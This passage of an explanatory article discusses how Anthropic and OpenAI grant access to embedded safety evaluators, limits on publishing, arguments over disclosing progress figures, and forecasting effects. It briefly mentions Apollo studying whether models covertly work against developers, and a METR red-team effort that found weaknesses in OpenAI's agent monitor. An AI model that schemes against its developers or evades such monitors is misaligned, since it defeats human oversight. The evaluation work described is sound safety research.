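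Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The company compares the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station permanently inside large banks. METR's access is similar to the inspectors', but its authority is not, since a bank can't choose its regulator or end the inspection.

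METR is the only evaluator with this much access. CNA describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in both get less information, and those in the lowest tier also need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of the August Risk Report.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Faculty directly for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

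OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "deep access" to model checkpoints (saved copies from stages of training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. The assessments are short and separate:

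- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce has six weeks to review the company's tests of how its models behave after post-training.
- Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

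These terms fall well short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read the company's Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

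Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what assessors examine. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired make much the same complaint. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* considers the four organisations good choices and the projects worthwhile, but agrees that the projects don't fulfil the pledge.

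The four assessments would tell forecasters little even if the assessors had more access, including to Slack, because none is about how fast OpenAI's models are improving or how much AI contributes to its research. METR will see checkpoints from the company's largest run, but it will be searching them for misbehaviour.

The publication terms would also limit what outside groups could publish. Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, according to thezvi. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Under terms like Apollo's, METR would probably have needed Anthropic's confirmation before quoting the researcher who credited hiring for much of the acceleration.

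### The case for disclosure

Governments and the public can't prepare for something they don't know is coming. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* (May 2025) gives the example of a model that can explain new ways to make biological weapons. Biosecurity experts need to know about it as soon as the company does, because defences take time to build. The article quotes Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who later advised the White House, saying that deliberate regulation is "simply impossible" if even experts don't know what companies are building.

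The same argument applies to the pace of progress. Suppose a government thinks AGI is four years away and needs three years to set up an agency to deal with it. If the pace has doubled and stays doubled, AGI is two years away, and the agency will be a year late even if work begins today. The government might learn of the faster pace from released models, but only after several had come out.

Disclosure also lets other people find mistakes. Transformer quotes Peter Wildeford's complaint that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". METR's criticism of Anthropic's August Risk Report supports him, since METR relied on the private version of the report. Wildeford also wants companies to disclose a major new capability when they notice it instead of when they release the model. For the unreleased models in METR's study, that might have given outsiders a few more weeks or months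 of notice.

Some of these arguments require only confidential disclosure. A biosecurity agency can prepare after a confidential warning, and a regulator can set up an agency using secret figures. But investors, other governments and independent researchers also need information to plan, and a regulator may misinterpret the figures if nobody else can check them.

### The case against

Companies mainly object that disclosure would help their competitors. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting METR's report, adding that a faster race would be more dangerous. According to a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI both worried that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

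The worry is more convincing for research methods than for compute totals or growth rates. Still, a company that learns from a rival's growth rate that it is behind may spend more or cut corners to catch up. It could also learn that it is well ahead and has time to be careful, so disclosure could speed up the race or slow it down. A company that wants to negotiate a common limit on the pace also needs such figures, because nobody can enforce the limit without measuring the pace. Jakub Pachocki made that judgement when he published OpenAI's log-perplexity.

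Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, argues that OpenAI's decision proves such numbers can't be very sensitive commercially. That doesn't follow for every company, because a firm has more to lose from disclosure if its curve shows that it has found something new than if it is level with its rivals.

Security is a stronger reason to limit evaluators' access than to withhold numbers from forecasters. Each outsider given a company laptop adds an account that a thief could compromise. Some of the evaluators' findings are also dangerous until the developer acts on them. METR lists an October project in which two researchers spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. Publishing these before OpenAI fixed them would have helped any person or agent trying to evade the monitor. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin,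 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to allow time for such repairs. A compute total or a growth rate needs no repair, so delaying its release in the same way would have little justification.

A newly listed company also has to consider securities law. Anthropic's restrictions on public statements are temporary, but the risk of lawsuits under Section 11 of the American Securities Act lasts longer. Section 11 lets investors sue over false statements and important omissions in the documents for a share sale. If Anthropic published a pretraining curve now, thezvi points out, an investor could ask why the company had left it out of those documents and then challenge every choice behind the numbers. Thezvi doesn't know how serious this risk is.

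This explains a delay better than it explains permanent silence. Microsoft has been a public company for decades and published its figure within days of OpenAI's. The law also requires companies to tell investors about important facts, such as the delay that Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus.

### Letting evaluators see the data and publish conclusions

METR's study of Anthropic is the fullest example of a compromise in which an evaluator sees confidential evidence and publishes its conclusions. Anthropic and OpenAI have disagreed with evaluators about who decides the wording. Amodei promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", but The Indian Express, citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic's position had reportedly softened by 8 October. OpenAI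 denied wanting approval over whole reports and said it redacts only confidential information.

Readers of such a report have to trust that the company handed over the right records, that the evaluator understood them, and that the redactions don't hide a reason to doubt the conclusion. METR acknowledged in a November post, reproduced by ETV Bharat, that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

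Even honest evaluators may lack the time to study everything a developer gives them, which makes full access less useful. According to Mother Jones, METR and Redwood researchers had six days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers acknowledged in their report that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

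Evaluators can keep data private and still reduce how much readers must take on trust. In a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence influenced its conclusions, so that readers could judge the rest for themselves. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this an essential part of the pilot.

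A second evaluator who used the same records without seeing the first one's estimate would provide a better check. If METR had put the acceleration at Anthropic at 1.9 and another group had independently found 1.3, readers would have learned how much such estimates depend on judgement. Companies could also publish figures after a delay. A year-old benchmark score is of little use to a rival but lets outsiders check whether an evaluator's estimate was right. Delayed figures wouldn't help a forecaster who needs to know today's pace, so they would have to supplement the evaluator's report.

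### How much full disclosure would narrow the forecasts

If every leading company published its training compute, pretraining loss, internal scores and use of AI in research, forecasters would know the current pace of progress, at least on measured tasks, without the distortions from release delays and selective announcements.

The effect on an arrival date can be estimated by treating the wait for AGI as the remaining distance divided by the pace of progress. Suppose forecasters agree only that AGI is 6 to 24 years away at the old pace, and that the current pace is 1.3 to 3 times the old one, which is the range METR found plausible for Anthropic. The table shows how their forecast changes if they learn the exact value of either the distance or the current pace, assuming the pace then stays constant.

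| What forecasters learn | Shortest wait | Longest wait | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0 years | 18.5 years | 16.5 years |
| The pace is 1.9 times the old one | 3.2 years | 12.6 years | 9.5 years |
| AGI is 12 years away at the old pace | 4.0 years | 9.2 years | 5.2 years |

Learning the pace cuts the range by a little over 40%, a large improvement from numbers that companies already have. Learning the distance would cut it by more than two thirds, but no company has that number. The distance depends on what AGI has to be able to do and how hard the missing abilities are to develop.

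Disclosure would also make the causes of progress much clearer. If OpenAI added training compute to its log-perplexity plot, outsiders could see how much of the improvement came from better methods. If Anthropic published how fast its computing power for experiments grew, outsiders could check whether AI or extra chips caused most of its acceleration. Some doubt would remain, because a company can't rerun the past year without AI.

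Full disclosure would help much less in predicting which abilities appear next. OpenAI has its entire pretraining record and still doesn't know what its next models will be able to do. If every company published its log-perplexity curve, forecasters could see whether models gain similar abilities at similar log-perplexity levels. But that evidence would come from past models, and the abilities most often named as missing, such as continuous learning, may not depend on better next-token prediction.

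More data will not settle what counts as AGI, and official definitions may add to the confusion. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered the federal government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and Business Standard reports that the order also called for a proposed federal definition within 60 days. A definition would make clear to companies which systems a rule covers, but it would also give forecasters another event to predict, with its own date.
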